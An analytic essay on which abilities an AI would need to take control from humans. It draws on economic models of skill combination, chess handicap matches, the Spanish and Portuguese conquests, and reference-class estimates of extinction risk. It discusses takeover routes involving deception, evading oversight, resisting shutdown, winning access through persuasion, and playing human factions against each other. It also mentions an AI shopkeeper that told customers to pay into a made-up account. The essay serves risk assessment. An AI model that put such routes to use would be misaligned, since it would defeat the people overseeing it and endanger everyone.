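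Taking control requires more skills than the lists for loss of control contain. Only RAND's list includes control of physical systems and survival without people. The others mostly cover how an AI escapes its overseers. An AI could be adequate at all seven of the safety report's capabilities and still be unable to run a country, win a war or keep a factory open.

### Necessary, sometimes necessary or only helpful?

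We can test whether every takeover requires an ability by looking for a plausible route that does without it. The routes in this table include secret preparation followed by an attack, an escape onto rented servers, and a gradual handover by people who trust the AI. How much skill is adequate depends on the plan and the defences against it.

| Ability | When an AI needs it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
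| Acting autonomously for long periods | Every route | An AI in control has to make decisions and deal with setbacks, even if people handed it the power |
| Resisting attempts to regain control | Every route | Without this, its power doesn't last |
| Getting physical work done | Every route | Its servers need electricity and repairs, whether people or machines provide them |
| Deception and oversight evasion | Some routes | It has to hide only from people who would and could stop it |
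| Situational awareness | Some routes | To hide its aims in tests, it has to know when people are watching or else always behave well |
| Theory of mind | Some routes | Deception and persuasion depend on it, but overwhelming force may not |
| Persuasion | Some routes | An AI with enough robots, or with authority over people already, may not need to win anyone over |
| Autonomous replication | Some routes | An escaped AI may need it, but a company may run all the copies that a trusted AI needs |
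| Hacking | Some routes | People may give the AI the access it would otherwise have to steal |
| Getting money and computing power | Some routes | An AI can use its owner's |
| Carrying on without people | Some routes | It is needed for extinction, but a ruler can keep its workers |
| AI research | Only helpful | It can improve other skills, but human researchers can do that too |
| Inventing new technology | Only helpful | It could be the decisive advantage, but an AI might win through trust or numbers instead |

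The three entries that every route needs are jobs that an AI can do in different ways, rather than single skills. It might use weapons, hidden copies of itself or loyal supporters to resist attempts to regain control, or it might make itself so useful that nobody dares to switch it off. It can get physical work done by building robots, paying people or giving orders to staff who already report to it. An AI that is very bad at one method may still do the job adequately by using another.

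An AI also needs less autonomy if people hand it power gradually. It doesn't need a long-term plan to gain power, because people do most of the transferring. But it still has to be good enough at the work they hand over. If it kept losing money or crashing the power grid, people would probably take the work back while they still could.

Deception is the hardest skill to classify as necessary or unnecessary. It is on every list, and an AI that wants power against human wishes usually has good reason to hide that. But in Kendiukhov's low-competence scenarios, AIs succeed without much secrecy, and an AI may no longer need to hide once it is too strong to stop. Deception therefore isn't always necessary, but an AI that was bad at it would depend on people being remarkably careless or already helpless.

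The label "only helpful" may fit AI research even though Bostrom's seed AI gets all its other superpowers from it. An AI that initially lacks the skills it needs might gain them without doing the research itself, because developers are already trying to improve their systems. The risk for the AI is that its developers will replace it with a different model instead.

If a company shows that its AI can't copy itself to outside servers, that is good evidence against an escape in which the AI has to spread by itself, but not against a takeover like Agent-5's in *AI 2027*, where the company runs the copies and officials hand over power. Showing that an AI lacks an ability rules out takeover only if every route to takeover needs that ability and nobody else can supply it. Few of the abilities on the published lists meet both conditions.

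Stix and colleagues advise developers and governments to limit where an AI works, what tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An AI that sorts old military documents, for instance, shouldn't be able to send orders. These limits can reduce the danger even before people agree on which skills an AI needs to take control, because they make several of the necessary tasks harder whichever skills it has. They also make the AI less useful, so Stix and colleagues expect growing pressure on companies and governments to relax them. A more capable AI might also persuade people to give it the access it lacks.

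## Can a great strength make up for a serious weakness?

Suppose a plan needs four skills, and an AI is five times as good as it has to be at one of them but slightly too weak at the other three. If skills add up, the surplus in one more than covers the shortfall in the others, but if the plan requires a minimum level of each skill, the AI fails on three of them. People who argue about takeover often assume one or the other without saying so, and that assumption can determine their conclusion.

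### Six ways to combine four skills

To compare the possibilities, divide the AI's level in each skill by the level the plan needs, so that a score of 1 is adequate. Suppose also that a score of 3 in any one skill is enough to overcome human defences. Here are three invented AIs:

- A scores (1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2). It is a little better than adequate at everything.
- B scores (5, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8). It is superb at one thing and not quite adequate at the rest.
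- C scores (5, 1, 1, 1). It is superb at one thing and just adequate at the rest.

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (the weakest skill) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 | A, C, B |
| Maximum (the strongest skill) | 1.2 | 5 | 5 | B and C tie, then A |
| Product (all four multiplied) | 2.07 | 2.56 | 5 | C, B, A |
| Arithmetic mean (the sum divided by 4) | 1.2 | 1.85 | 2 | C, B, A |
| Harmonic mean (4 divided by the sum of 1/score) | 1.2 | 1.01 | 1.25 | C, A, B |
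| Every score at least 1, and one at least 3 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Only C passes |

C never ranks below B, because it is at least as good as B at everything. The ranking of A and B depends on the rule. B looks more dangerous than A under the product and the arithmetic mean, but less dangerous under the minimum and the harmonic mean. Under the threshold-plus-spike model, A fails because it has no spike, and B fails because of its three weaknesses.

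Economists have a formula that covers the first five rules, at least as far as their rankings go:

(Σ w_i c_i^ρ)^(1/ρ)

c_i is the score in skill i, and w_i is the weight of that skill. The weights add up to 1, and each is ¼ in this example. ρ (rho) sets how easily one skill replaces another. At ρ = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, so a point gained in one skill makes up for a point lost in another. As ρ approaches 0 it gives the fourth root of the product of the scores, and at ρ = −1 it gives the harmonic mean. Very large negative values of ρ bring the result close to the lowest score, and very large positive values bring it close to the highest.

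B ranks above A until ρ falls to about −0.18, and C ranks above A until ρ falls to about −1.38. So a fairly small disagreement about ρ can change which AI ranks as more dangerous.

When ρ is negative, there is also a limit to how much a strength can raise the overall score. Under the harmonic mean, even an infinitely good best skill would raise B's score to only 1.07, below A's 1.2. The product has no such limit. Doubling the best skill doubles the overall score, so a large enough strength can offset any weakness except a score of zero on some skill.

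No value of ρ reproduces the threshold-plus-spike rule, because the formula changes smoothly while the rule switches abruptly from fail to pass. Under the rule, an AI that scored (3, 1, 1, 1) would pass and one that scored 2.9 in all four skills would fail, even though the second looks at least as dangerous. The chance of success probably rises steeply near each threshold instead of jumping from zero to one, so it would be unwise to rely on a score of 0.99 for protection.

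Nobody has measured ρ for a takeover. It probably differs between parts of a plan, and making things is the part economists understand best.

### One bad part among thousands

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned at a low temperature. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the accident to explain a kind of production in which a mistake in any task can ruin the whole product. His formula for expected output is

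E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_n) × n × B

The important part here is the term in brackets, which multiplies the q values together. There are n tasks, and each q is the share of the good's value that remains after a worker does one of them. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the good or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Outside the brackets, k is the amount of capital, α sets how much capital helps, and B is the output per worker with one unit of capital when everyone works perfectly.

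Helen Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an AI that ran a small shop at Anthropic and sometimes told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When it did, it lost the money, however well it had handled the rest of the sale.

In Kremer's model, q can't exceed 1, so no task can have a score of 5. Perfect work on one task prevents a loss there but can't make up for losses on other tasks. A great strength therefore helps much less than in the simple product above.

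The model is also stricter than taking the minimum, because every imperfect task lowers the result, not only the worst one. An AI that does 19 tasks perfectly and has a 50% chance of succeeding at the last one succeeds half the time. An AI with a 90% chance at each of 20 tasks succeeds only 12% of the time, even though its weakest skill is much better. Kremer found that more skilled workers use more complicated technologies, with more tasks, and the same reasoning suggests that an error-prone AI should choose a short plan. At 90% per task, a five-task plan would succeed 59% of the time.

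Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. Likewise, adding copies of an AI doesn't make up for a weakness they all share. He allows an exception for backups, such as a second pilot who takes over if the first fails. If each of those 20 tasks had an independent backup that was also 90% reliable, the chance of success would rise from 12% to 82%. But copies of one AI are poor backups because they tend to make the same mistakes, and a backup can't help if the first mistake has already alerted the police.

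The timing of a weakness also matters. In a variant of the model, workers do the tasks in sequence and can stop work on an item once it is spoiled. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands only if the rest was acceptable. The best workers do the last stages, because mistakes there destroy the most valuable work. Similarly, an AI that was bad at raising money could often try again, but one that was bad at the final confrontation could lose everything it had built up.

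### Attackers need one opening

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes two ways that individual contributions can determine how much of a shared good a community gets. In some cases the community gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person maintains one section of a river embankment and the town floods at the lowest section. In others it gets the largest, as when there is a single overwhelmingly important prize that anyone's effort might win. For example, a country looking for a vaccine needs only one laboratory to succeed.

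Both rules can apply in the same conflict, because the defenders depend on their weakest system and the intruder on its best attempt. If a hundred computer systems each have a 99% chance of resisting an intruder, and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%. B is as good as C at breaking in, where its poor management of factories doesn't matter.

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analysed a contest in which both sides choose how hard to fight on several fronts. The defender has to win on all of them and the attacker on only one. They found that if there are enough fronts, the defender gains nothing, even with an advantage on each. Sometimes the defender does best to surrender without fighting.

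In this model, an AI with one strong skill has an advantage while it is trying to take control, but a disadvantage once it has succeeded. Keeping control depends on its worst skill, because it has to keep its electricity on, its servers safe and its helpers loyal while its opponents look for one opening.

Both conclusions depend on a single loss being fatal, which it often isn't. A bank that loses one account to hackers stays in business, and an AI with many data centres could survive losing one. Defenders can also layer their protection so that an intruder has to get through every layer. An intruder with a 50% chance of getting through each of five independent layers succeeds about 3% of the time. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each layer rather than the highest of them, so an AI attacking layered defences needs several of its skills to be good enough.

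In a fight, opponents also look for weaknesses. Mistakes in Kremer's factory happen at random, but an enemy who discovers that an AI is easy to fool will keep fooling it.

### Brilliant at work, hopeless at conquest?

titotal thinks AIs will have plenty of weaknesses to find. Developers remove the flaws that stop an AI from doing its job well, but they have little reason to remove the others. Bobby Fischer, a world chess champion, believed in wild conspiracy theories, and this did no harm to his chess. titotal expects AIs to be similarly brilliant in the areas they were trained for and unreliable elsewhere, especially at conquering the planet, for which nobody trains them. There is no collection of successful secret global conspiracies to learn from.

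An AI could try to correct its own faults, but it would have to rely on its own faulty judgement to do so. In titotal's example, an AI that starts out almost certain the Earth is flat would explain away each new piece of evidence with a more elaborate conspiracy theory, rather than gradually becoming a good scientist.

One reader replied that companies will train AIs in much of what a takeover needs, such as planning, persuasion, computer security and running large organisations. Taking control has much more in common with running a multinational company than playing chess has with judging conspiracy theories. Such training makes weakness in planning or persuasion less likely, but it gives an AI little practice at surviving an attack by an army.

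Another reply was that an AI would know what it was bad at and avoid plans that depended on it. titotal answered that a long plan involving many unpredictable people is bound to include steps for which the AI has too little data. In Kremer's terms, the AI can shorten the list of tasks but can't choose only those where its q is close to 1.

A different argument is that the AI may not need the missing skill at all. When chess computers first beat the best humans, grandmasters probably still judged positions better. The computers didn't need superior judgement to win because they could search through so many possible moves.

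Such weaknesses can last a long time. The Spectator's *Man and machine* describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish, one of the world's strongest chess programs, rated its position as almost certainly winning. Its opponent, Leela Chess Zero, gave up its queen to set up a fortress, a position the other side can't break into. Humans can easily recognize that such a fortress holds. Stockfish could not, but it still won the match.

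Strong Go programs had a worse weakness. They could beat the best humans in normal play, but intermediate players who learned about the flaw could exploit it and win. The programs had reached that level without a skill that had seemed essential to it, and lacking it mattered only when an opponent exploited the weakness.

Search can replace judgement in chess because both are ways of finding a good move, so ρ in the constant-elasticity formula is high for that pair. Skill at hacking and skill at repairing a power station serve different purposes, so their ρ is presumably much lower. The chess argument is therefore strong evidence that an AI may do a necessary task in an unfamiliar way, but only weak evidence that it can succeed without doing the task. titotal's argument is strongest for tasks where no other skill can substitute for the missing one.

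### Playing without a queen

An AI that tries to take control may also lack resources such as factories, money and soldiers. Robert Miles has compared humanity's chances against a much smarter AI to an amateur's chances against a chess grandmaster. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal pointed out that an amateur can win with enough extra pieces, and tested how many it takes.

titotal has an estimated rating of about 1100, far below a master's 2200 or so, and Stockfish 14 has about 3549. The usual formula gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million in an even game. With pieces removed from Stockfish's side, the results were:

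| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | Won 9 of 10 games |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| Rook | Needed about 50 games to get one win |
| Knight | Lost every time |

The method was to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points of material against 30, or 30% more. After both sides have lost their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish has fewer pieces to set traps with.

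A rook is worth nearly as much as two bishops by that count, but it was far less useful to titotal. It starts in a corner and usually comes into play late. By then Stockfish had gradually eliminated the lead. Similarly, an army that needs six months to mobilise may be little help against an AI that needs six weeks.

However, Stockfish wasn't built to play from far behind. It chooses moves as if its opponent will reply well, so it may pass up tricks that would fool a person. Several programmers have since adapted Leela Chess Zero to play with missing pieces, with much better results.

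In November 2025, players in Jerusalem with ratings from 1900 to 2463 competed for prize money against the chess program Leela. The players had an extra rook and plenty of time to think, while Leela played quickly and ran up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Leela still won 18 of the 31 games and lost only five, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The people who beat it all played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, has also lost to it at short time limits.

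| Missing from the program's side | Time for each player | Human opponents | Program's result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players, games averaging a rating of 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
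| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| Knight | A few minutes | Nakamura | Won 14–2 | Kaufman |
| Queen | Even less | Nakamura | Drew the match | Kaufman |

The change is most striking when the program plays without its queen. titotal found it easy to beat Stockfish this way, but by late 2025 a person needed to be close to the strength of an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even with Leela in fast games. titotal's games weren't played at the same speed, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, they show that it is unsafe to conclude from one program's failure that no program could overcome the same handicap.

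There are limits to how much a great strength can make up for, however. In another challenge, the program played without its queen and its opponents without a knight, with $300 for the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried and only one, Jeffery Xiong, succeeded, winning by 20 points to 14 after a losing score on his first day. Players had only three or four minutes for most of a game, and more time would have helped them noticeably. When the program played without a rook, it performed about 600 rating points worse against humans who had 90 minutes than against humans who had three.

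So great skill can make up for a large material disadvantage, but less so when the opponent has time to think. A missing queen is a lack of resources rather than skill, though, so these games don't show whether an AI's brilliant planning could make up for poor persuasion.

titotal doesn't claim to know what would count as an extra queen against a real AI. The world offers secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which help the cleverer side, but humans might have an enormous advantage in resources if they caught the AI early. A commenter objected that a superintelligence wouldn't let people discover there was a fight until it had already won. In chess, both players at least know when the game has started.

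### When the last weakness goes

If one weakness is holding an AI back, fixing it can make a sudden difference. If an AI scores (5, 1, 1, 0.8), raising the last score to 1 increases its arithmetic mean from 1.95 to 2, which an evaluator could easily miss. But the AI now passes the threshold-plus-spike rule, which it failed before.

A serious weakness can have a large effect even without a sharp threshold. An AI that scores 5, 5, 5 and 0.2 on four skills has a harmonic mean of 0.71. Making one of its strong skills ten times better would raise the mean only to 0.74, while raising the weak skill to 1 would bring it to 2.5.

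Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies how people use AI, describes a real example in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025). AIs could already summarise a book well enough for a slide presentation, but they had to build the slides by writing computer code, and the results were dull. When Google released a much better image generator, its AI could draw each slide as a picture. Poor images had been the bottleneck, so the AI didn't need to get much better at understanding books.

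The historian Thomas Hughes noticed that the growth of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem, which he called a "reverse salient." Companies concentrate their work on such problems, so an AI ability that seems permanently out of reach may arrive soon after they decide it matters. This is a reason to doubt that an AI's most obvious weakness will protect people for long, at least when customers would pay to have it fixed.

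But sudden jumps may be less common than these examples suggest. In Sana Labs' interview *Ethan Mollick*, Mollick said that AI's abilities mostly expand steadily, with an occasional leap such as the arrival of reasoning models. An AI may also have several weaknesses, as B does, and an observer can't easily tell which repair will be the last it needs.

Some bottlenecks don't depend on ability. As One Useful Thing notes, an AI might find promising drugs ten times as fast, but trials would still need patients and time. An AI building its own chip factory would face a similar wait.

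An AI can sometimes make up for a weakness by getting a person to help. In one study, GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 major medical reviews in two days, work that would normally take about 12 years of human labour, and it was more accurate than the human reviewers. It couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data, so it still needed an expert for a few small jobs. An AI planning a takeover could hire someone for such jobs, but that person might notice the plan.

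In *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, the economist Charles Jones uses both weak links and the opposite effect to model why some countries are so much richer than others. Problems at one point in a production chain can greatly reduce output, because the inputs depend on one another. But consumers can easily replace one finished product with another, so the most productive industries have a disproportionate effect on output. With both effects, the model can generate 50-fold differences in income between countries.

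A takeover might combine skills in much the same way. Each plan is a chain, but the AI has to choose only one plan. If a plan is as good as its weakest step, the AI's prospects depend on

max over plans p of (min over skills i in p of c_i)

Suppose an AI has three plans whose weakest steps score 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, where 1 is adequate. It can use the third plan, so the failures in the other two don't matter. If defenders make the third plan's weakest step harder, so that its score falls to 0.8, the AI has no adequate plan left. If the AI then thinks of a fourth plan that avoids its own weaknesses, the defenders have to start again.

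## What do historical conquests show about the advantage needed?

In the early 1500s, small groups of Europeans took control of regions with millions of inhabitants. They weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered, and they were much worse at some things, such as speaking the local languages. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that an AI might take over the world with similarly modest advantages.

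He was answering people who thought an AI would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a later review of his own post, he calls one version of this view "The China Argument". The argument is that China is far more capable than any single person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would also have to be far more capable than any person.

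### Three campaigns

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) gives about 400 soldiers, while lecture notes from the University of Warwick give up to 600 on foot and 16 on horseback. On his way to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, he gained allies who resented Aztec rule. The emperor let him into the city, and Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him.

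The Spanish governor then sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, because the expedition was illegal. Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army. But the people of Tenochtitlan had begun to rebel, and in mid-1520 the Spaniards had to fight their way out with heavy losses. They came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish soldiers, roughly 1% of an army that included between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, and won.

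Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, he landed on the day Atahualpa won control of the empire after five years of civil war. Pizarro promised to come in peace, ambushed Atahualpa at their meeting and gave orders through him for months before killing him. The Spaniards then ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped and led a rebellion. Spanish dominance wasn't complete until 1572.

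In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the strategic harbours of the Indian Ocean and shut out other traders. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles the enemy had more cannons. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque completed the plan by 1513, but this overstates his success, since his attack on Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, failed that year.

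Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with technology and strategic skill that are better than its opponents', "but not that much better". He doesn't think technology was enough by itself. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

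### Steel, smallpox and allies

Historians give much more of the credit to circumstances and to other people. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall denies that small numbers of Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. He emphasises their thousands of native and Black allies, and says many native people saw the fighting as a civil war. Dyck (2024) explains in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* that Restall counts many of these Africans and Indigenous people as conquistadors themselves.

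The blog Far Outliers (2012) quotes Restall's explanation of why the Spanish conquests succeeded. He names three main factors, which are disease, disunity among the native peoples, and Spanish steel. He thinks expeditions like those of Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing.

Kokotajlo had based his post on Wikipedia articles, so he wrote down some predictions and tested them by reading a nineteenth-century history by William Prescott. He reports the results in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. Smallpox killed many of Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and Cortés had ruled through the captive emperor for months before it arrived. Kokotajlo concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50%.

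The lower figure, a 10% chance of success, is consistent with Restall's view because it still makes failure very likely. If Kokotajlo's higher figure is right, disease mattered much less than Restall thinks. One reader objected that Prescott's history was a poor guide because later historians have had far more documents. Kokotajlo has since read other histories and still stands by his conclusion.

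Kokotajlo and Restall disagree more clearly about cunning. Kokotajlo guessed that better strategy and diplomacy explained the part of the conquerors' success that technology could not. In an ICT News report, Restall rejects the idea that the Aztecs lost to superior cunning, because they were accomplished diplomats themselves. After reading Prescott, Kokotajlo rated his own prediction about Aztec diplomacy "unclear".

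The evidence for an advantage in experience is better. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before he set out, while the Incas knew nothing about what had happened to the Aztecs. Atahualpa's men walked into the ambush unarmed. The Aztecs had good information about Cortés's movements, but they had to lose battles to learn what cannons, cavalry and warships could do.

The table sorts the main factors in each conquest. The division is a matter of judgement, particularly between skill and luck in finding allies.

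| | Strongest advantage | Skills that only had to be adequate | Luck and circumstance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | Horses, steel weapons and armour, and 13 boats on the lake around the capital | Bargaining with local peoples, commanding a mixed army | Smallpox, and widespread resentment of the Aztecs |
| Pizarro | Surprise, based on knowledge of Cortés's methods, plus horses and steel | Ruling through captive and puppet emperors | Civil war and an epidemic |
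| Afonso | Better ships, and probably better cannon and armour | Fighting on land, finding allies, holding ports | Conflicts between local rulers |

Even the technological advantages had limits. The supplement *Chapter 1 Additional Material* calls the contribution of Spanish firearms in Mexico debatable. Many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments* says that Spanish weapons alone couldn't have overcome the Mexicans' numbers.

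The conquests therefore fit the threshold-plus-spike model only loosely. No single strength beat a healthy and united opponent. Disease and division weakened the defences until steel and horses were enough. An AI with a moderate advantage might likewise succeed during a war or a pandemic and fail in a calmer year. Kokotajlo once cautioned that his lesson might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but later withdrew the caveat. His best reason was that Afonso succeeded without a plague or a civil war, though Afonso was trying to control much less.

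### How a small force grows

In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey you. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, who can include defeated rivals, so a force of 500 doesn't have to defeat millions of people at once.

Suppose a conqueror starts with 500 soldiers and every victory doubles his army. Eight victories in a row would give him 128,000, which is within the range of estimates for the army that took Tenochtitlan. If he wins each fight with probability w, his chance of winning all eight is w⁸:

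| Chance of winning each fight | Chance of winning all eight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

These numbers are invented, and Cortés survived at least one serious defeat, but the example shows how a moderate advantage can compound over repeated fights. Raising the chance of winning each fight from 50% to 80% makes the whole campaign more than 40 times as likely to succeed. Even so, five out of six conquerors with an 80% chance in each fight would fail.

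In the discussion after the talk, one participant suggested that once an advantage passes some threshold, the extent of a conquest may depend more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the advantage. Another asked why, in that case, nobody had ever conquered the whole world. Kokotajlo answered that communication and loyalty become harder to maintain as an empire grows. A third participant added that large premodern empires tended to stop growing at around 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire reached about 110 million but soon split in a war of succession.

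Copies of one AI could communicate instantly and might never fight over who should inherit power, so distance might limit them less than it limited human conquerors. But the historical examples are all conquests of regions, not of the whole world.

The conquerors also deepened their control slowly. Spaniards in Mexico kept the existing systems of tribute and worked through local elites, and one commenter noted that the last native rebellion there ended only in 1933. Kokotajlo thinks a people has been conquered once it no longer has a realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if most of the harm comes later. That standard suits AI takeover, which is about who holds lasting power, but it makes a conquest hard to date.

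### What an AI would have and lack

An AI could copy itself onto any suitable hardware it controlled, whereas Cortés had to wait for ships to bring reinforcements. The conquistadors also fought each other, and Pizarro's men even had a civil war while conquering Peru, yet the Spaniards still won. Kokotajlo expects AIs to coordinate at least as well as the conquistadors did, so rivalry among AIs might not stop them from taking control.

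In other ways, the conquistadors had it easier than an AI would. Spain and Portugal sent reinforcements, though only a small part of what they could have sent, and Afonso had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro. Cortés and Pizarro may have got their audiences with emperors partly because they claimed to represent a powerful state. They could then physically seize the emperors, which an AI would need people or robots to do.

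Cortés's soldiers could eat local food and carry their own weapons, but living in a city run by the Aztecs still nearly destroyed them. An AI would depend on its opponents for electricity and hardware from the start, and they could also switch it off.

Kokotajlo suggests that AIs could avoid some of these problems by advising one group of humans against another instead of fighting humans directly. By the time their side won, the AIs might be the real rulers. Cortés also relied on other people for skills he lacked. Indigenous accounts of the conquest give a central role to La Malinche, a native woman and one of the go-betweens who helped him form alliances.

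Surprise would probably be harder for an AI to repeat. Pizarro could use Cortés's methods more than a decade later because the Incas had never heard of them. Kokotajlo thinks that if the Aztecs had been able to watch the Spaniards in the Caribbean for twenty years, they would probably have defeated Cortés and even much larger invasions. Today, news of a failed AI takeover would spread within hours, and people have discussed AI takeover for decades, so an AI would probably need a method they hadn't expected.

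### The expeditions that failed

Conquerors who lost are less famous, so a list of well-known conquests will contain mostly winners. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, offers historical analogies for the dangers of superintelligence. Its section on takeover includes Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the Normans, the Manchus and the Bolsheviks, and nearly all its examples are successes. Such a list can show what successful conquerors had, but not how many others had the same things and failed.

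Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit his argument. He already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be similar conquests around the same time, and then found Afonso. This makes his evidence stronger than if he had chosen all three after the fact. However, he can't find many failures by looking for successful conquerors, and three conquests by Iberians aren't independent evidence. Pizarro learned directly from Cortés, so his success is partly a second test of the same method.

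The failures suggest what else the winners needed:

- Hernando de Soto spent years crossing what is now the southeastern United States in search of cities of gold that never materialised, according to Publishers Weekly's *Conquistadores*, a review of a history of the conquests. He had no rich empire to capture.
- Kokotajlo estimates that between six and twelve other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. They lacked supplies as well as a target, and both Cortés and Pizarro came close to the same fate.
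- Manco Inca's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. These Spaniards presumably had much the same equipment as Pizarro's men, but they faced people who now knew them as enemies.
- The Spaniards did much worse against the Maya. A critic of Kokotajlo's analogy says that the Maya were more fragmented and therefore more resilient, since capturing one ruler didn't bring the rest under control.
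- The same critic says the Portuguese achieved nothing of note in Japan, even less in China, and only a minor position in India.

The Maya case suggests that division can also hinder a conqueror. Quarrels between neighbouring peoples gave Cortés allies, but he and Pizarro also benefited from centralised empires whose subjects were used to obeying one person. The AI equivalent might be a society whose governments distrust each other but whose companies all run on a few cloud providers.

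Kokotajlo's cases refute the claim that a small force can never take over a much larger society without being better at everything. One success is enough for that, however he found it. Selection matters more for his conclusion about how often such attempts succeed, because estimating that requires counting the failures as well.

### Which events should count?

The conquistadors succeeded two times out of two if we count only expeditions that confronted the Aztec or Inca empire and treat each conquest as a single attempt. Including the six to twelve parties that starved or found little lowers the success rate to between 14% and 25%. Both figures are correct, but the first is about the chance of winning after finding an empire, while the second is about the chance that an adventurer who sets out will end up ruling one.

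Zach Freitas-Groff faced the same difficulty on a much larger scale in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He looked for reference classes, which are sets of past events similar enough to the arrival of superhuman AI to give a starting estimate of its effects. He planned to then adjust that estimate for the ways AI is different. His classes include the appearance of unusually intelligent species, the growth of governments and corporations, major inventions, defective products and other threats of human extinction.

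One of his comparisons concerns megafauna, the large animals that humans encountered as they spread around the world. About half of the species died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only intelligent newcomer that counts, the estimated extinction rate is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, including humans, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of the others caused such extinctions. Averaging over more species gives very different results:

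| Species that count as intelligent newcomers | Number | Average share of megafauna species each one wiped out |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 50% |
| Great apes | 8 | 6.25% |
| Primates | 450 | 0.11% |

The estimate falls by a factor of 450 without any new evidence about mammoths. The top row fits the view that humans crossed a threshold of intelligence that other apes never reached, and that AI will cross another. The bottom row fits the view that humans are a rare exception among clever animals.

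Freitas-Groff's estimates based on humans also depend on how he measures time. If AI changes the world as slowly as a new species does, they fall to zero for the first ten years. If he measures time by the amount of computation instead, AI's effect in those ten years is about a quarter of the effect humans had on the megafauna over thousands of years.

Combining his classes in several ways, he estimates the chance of human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He also estimates that AI would control 5% to 60% of current human resources. The second range is not the probability of a takeover, because AI could control many resources with people's approval.

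Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering with a different set of examples. Freitas-Groff accepts this problem but thinks the exercise still shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. For example, people who give most weight to humans' effect on other animals should worry more.

But his estimates can't settle how capable an AI has to be, because he assumes in all of them that it is already superhuman. The conquistadors are a closer match for an AI with a modest advantage, but there are only a few such conquests, and nobody has a complete list of the attempts.

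## How are uneven abilities measured, and what do the 2026 results show?

AI models can beat experts at some hard tasks but fail at tasks most people find easy. Researchers call this profile "jagged". The term describes unevenness relative to humans, who are uneven too, so an AI with the same strengths and weaknesses as humans would count as smooth. Bengio and colleagues report that the leading systems of early 2026 struggled to count objects in a picture, reason about physical space, and recover from basic errors during long tasks.

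### A jaggedness index

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a way to put a number on this. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start by comparing an AI's score on each test with the scores of a group of people. They subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. The result, a z-score, is the number of standard deviations by which the AI is above or below the average person in the group. They then cut off extreme values at a limit C, for example 3, so that a z-score of 8 becomes 3:

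z_i = max(−C, min(C, (x_i − μ_i) ÷ σ_i))

Here x_i is the AI's score on test i, and μ_i and σ_i are the human average and standard deviation. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the AI's clipped z-scores across all N tests:

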